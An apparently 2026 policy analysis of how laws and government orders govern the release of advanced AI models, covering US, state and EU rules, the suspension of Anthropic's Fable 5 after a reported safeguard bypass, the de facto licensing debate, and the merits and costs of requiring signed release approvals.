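A law could require someone to approve a release, a developer to disclose information about it, or machines to enforce the approval decision. Most current rules for advanced models focus on disclosure. None of the measures below requires a cryptographic signature before a model can run.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.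 Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner examined it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

California's SB 53 goes further on disclosure. Its main duties, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they review their risk assessments before deploying a model and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes, including by insiders. When they deploy a new model to outsiders, they must also publish a report with a summary of those assessments.

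Under SB 53, unauthorized modification of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If an employee swapped C-4's weights and nobody was hurt, Calder probably wouldn't have to report it under that heading.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act is now closer to California's law, but developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. The act also lets a new state office write rules, though a duty to sign models might still need a new law.

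Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says these developers will need an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028. The auditor doesn't approve individual releases. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

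The EU's AI Act gives its regulator stronger powers. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers don't include approving models before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the Act's voluntary code of practice advises developers to put core technical safety measures in place before releasing any general-purpose model, open or closed.

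| Measure | Outside approval before release | Disclosure | Technical enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Not required | Early government access, voluntary | None |
| US export-control order, 12 June 2026 | Licence needed before foreign nationals could use two named models | None to the public | None specified |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Company describes its own security |
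| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Safety protocols, incidents within 72 hours | No signing rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Similar to California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | No signing rule |
| EU AI Act and code | Not required, though the Commission can act later | Documents and evaluations on request | No signing rule |

These laws could still make signing binding on a company that chose it. If Calder's published framework promised that three named people would sign every release, SB 53 would oblige Calder to keep the promise. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask to see the signatures. But that obligation might lead a cautious lawyer to advise Calder to promise less.

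### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government has already stopped a release without holding any key. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

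The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the order "a last resort".

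Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested several other models, and all of them could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The government cleared Mythos 5 for a limited group on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for others to check.

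The legal basis for the order was also in doubt. Commerce used a letter that tells one company it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt "releases" any technology, since the user never sees the weights, and calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A lawsuit was filed on 23 June. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, but says export law fits weights much better than it fits remote use of a model.

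### Does the US already license AI models?

Many critics say the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider launch.

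The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The White House disagrees. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), an official said the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

The critics are more convincing about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had just seen the government shut off a competitor's models and was hardly free to refuse. It is harder to say whether every developer of an advanced model now needs permission in practice, because the public evidence covers two companies over about a month and the framework is secret.

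Sexton wants Congress to make vetting mandatory, as it is for medicines and cars. Under a voluntary system, a company can withdraw at any time, and the government has to improvise when something goes wrong. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June order fell short.

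Opponents worry about who will run the process. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers that companies keep sharing models with government testers voluntarily. Speed is another concern, because developers release new models every few months and Sexton admits that agencies such as the drug regulator can take years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton says it needs at least $100 million.

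Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without a new law. Sexton thinks the government already has a standing veto, in which case a statute would mainly add rules and limits. Just Security, writing about the executive order, argued that courts would quickly block any licensing scheme without a basis in statute. If that is right, a new law would create a power that officials don't really have. The June order supports Sexton's view, since it kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days and no court stopped it, though a court might have blocked a longer ban.

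### What a signature would have added

When the government cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the public couldn't tell exactly what it had cleared. A signed approval could have recorded the model's hash, the safeguards, the permitted users and the date. An investigator could then check whether the deployed system matched the one officials had approved.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards, so a signature on the weights alone couldn't have distinguished them. It also wouldn't have shown whether Anthropic had installed the new classifier that helped end the dispute.

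Refusals need a record too, because a missing signature might mean that officials found a danger or that nobody had started the review. A law could require the agency to sign and date each refusal and give its reasons, and could let the developer challenge it in court. Some of the reasons might have to stay secret, but a judge could still read them.

A signature could not have settled whether export law covers a chatbot's answers. It also could not have settled how dangerous Amazon's method was, because the two sides disagreed about what the evidence meant. An official can sign the result of a poor test, so a signature does not show that the test was good.

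### What outside keys could cost

An outside signer can delay a repair as well as a launch. Anthropic fixed the problem Amazon had found by changing a classifier. If a government had to sign every such change, urgent fixes could be delayed even longer than if Calder's executives had to sign them. Rozenshtein points out that export controls on the weights could keep Anthropic's foreign employees from working on a fix. Calder should therefore require the outside key only for releasing new models and widening access.

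Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the unpublished US framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Established developers could then design their models to meet rules their competitors hadn't seen. RUSI worries about governments pressuring companies, because a company that negotiates alone has little power to refuse. Published standards would help with both problems.

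Governments can put pressure on signers. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would accept only software that Apple had signed, so the order in effect required Apple to sign it too. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. A government might similarly order Calder's signers to approve a version with weaker safeguards for the government's own use. Signers abroad could refuse more easily, unless the government also controlled the servers.

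Control over who gets a powerful model early is valuable in itself. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party access before an election and denies it to the other. Nothing in the published rules would reveal this. Logging every approval, with the names of the permitted users, would make such favouritism easier to discover, and requiring an auditor's signature as well as the government's would make it harder to carry out.

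None of these arrangements can control a model that someone else has already published. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's test, and no American key could have switched it off. A release key held in Washington might still delay the most capable American models, which could be worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair their systems. But the June order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find flaws.
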